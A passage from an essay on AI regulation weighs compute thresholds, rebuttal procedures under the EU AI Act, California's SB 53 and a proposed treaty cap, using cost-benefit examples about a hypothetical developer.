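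A right to rebut costs money and can exempt dangerous models. Suppose ten models are just above the threshold and eight of them are harmless. All ten developers apply for an exception, each application takes €1 million of work by the developer and the regulator, and the eight harmless models succeed. This saves €40 million in duties, or €5 million per model, and costs €10 million in paperwork. But if each of the two dangerous models has a one-in-ten chance of being exempted, and each exempted one causes €100 million of harm, the expected harm is €20 million. The procedure still produces a net gain of about €11 million, including the expected €1 million saving in duties on the dangerous models. If the harm were €200 million per model, the procedure would produce a net loss of about €9 million.

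California's approach therefore has some merit. Officials can't favor friends by granting them exceptions, and nobody has to judge a model from its developer's own forecasts. SB 53 also requires much less of a small developer than the AI Act does. If Clara's model were just above California's threshold and her revenue well below $500 million, she would mainly have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. The state could reasonably require that even for a harmless model, without arguing about whether it was harmless.

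### Burdens in proportion to the evidence

The less we know about whether models just above a threshold are dangerous, the less a law should require of their developers. In the earlier example, testing costs €5 million and prevents €100 million of harm if the model is dangerous, so it is worth requiring only if more than 5% of such models are dangerous. A report that cost €100,000 and prevented a tenth of the harm would be worth requiring if more than 1% were dangerous. A ban that cost the developer €50 million would be justified only if more than 50% were dangerous, even if nothing milder worked.

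If the evidence suggested that 2% of the models near the line were dangerous, Clara could accept that she should file a report and still object to the tests, without having to propose a better threshold. The experts in the Oxford survey took a similar view of compute. On average, they agreed that companies crossing a compute threshold should assess the risks further (0.97) and notify an independent public body (0.79), but they didn't want compute alone to determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

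This requirement is much less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If an untested dangerous model could cause €100 billion of harm, testing would be worth €5 million even if only one model in 20,000 were dangerous. At one in 100,000, the tests would no longer be worth their cost. Nobody can say which figure is right for models just above 10^25, so two honest officials could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

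Lawmakers would at least have to say how much harm they feared and how likely they thought it was, so that people like Clara could challenge them. They might also be able to demand less of developers at first and more once the tests had found something. Governments that might one day agree to a treaty cap wouldn't have that option. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would impose the heaviest burden of all, based on what the team calls its best guess, and only a very great danger could justify that. Clara couldn't rebut it with test results either, because she couldn't legally train the model.
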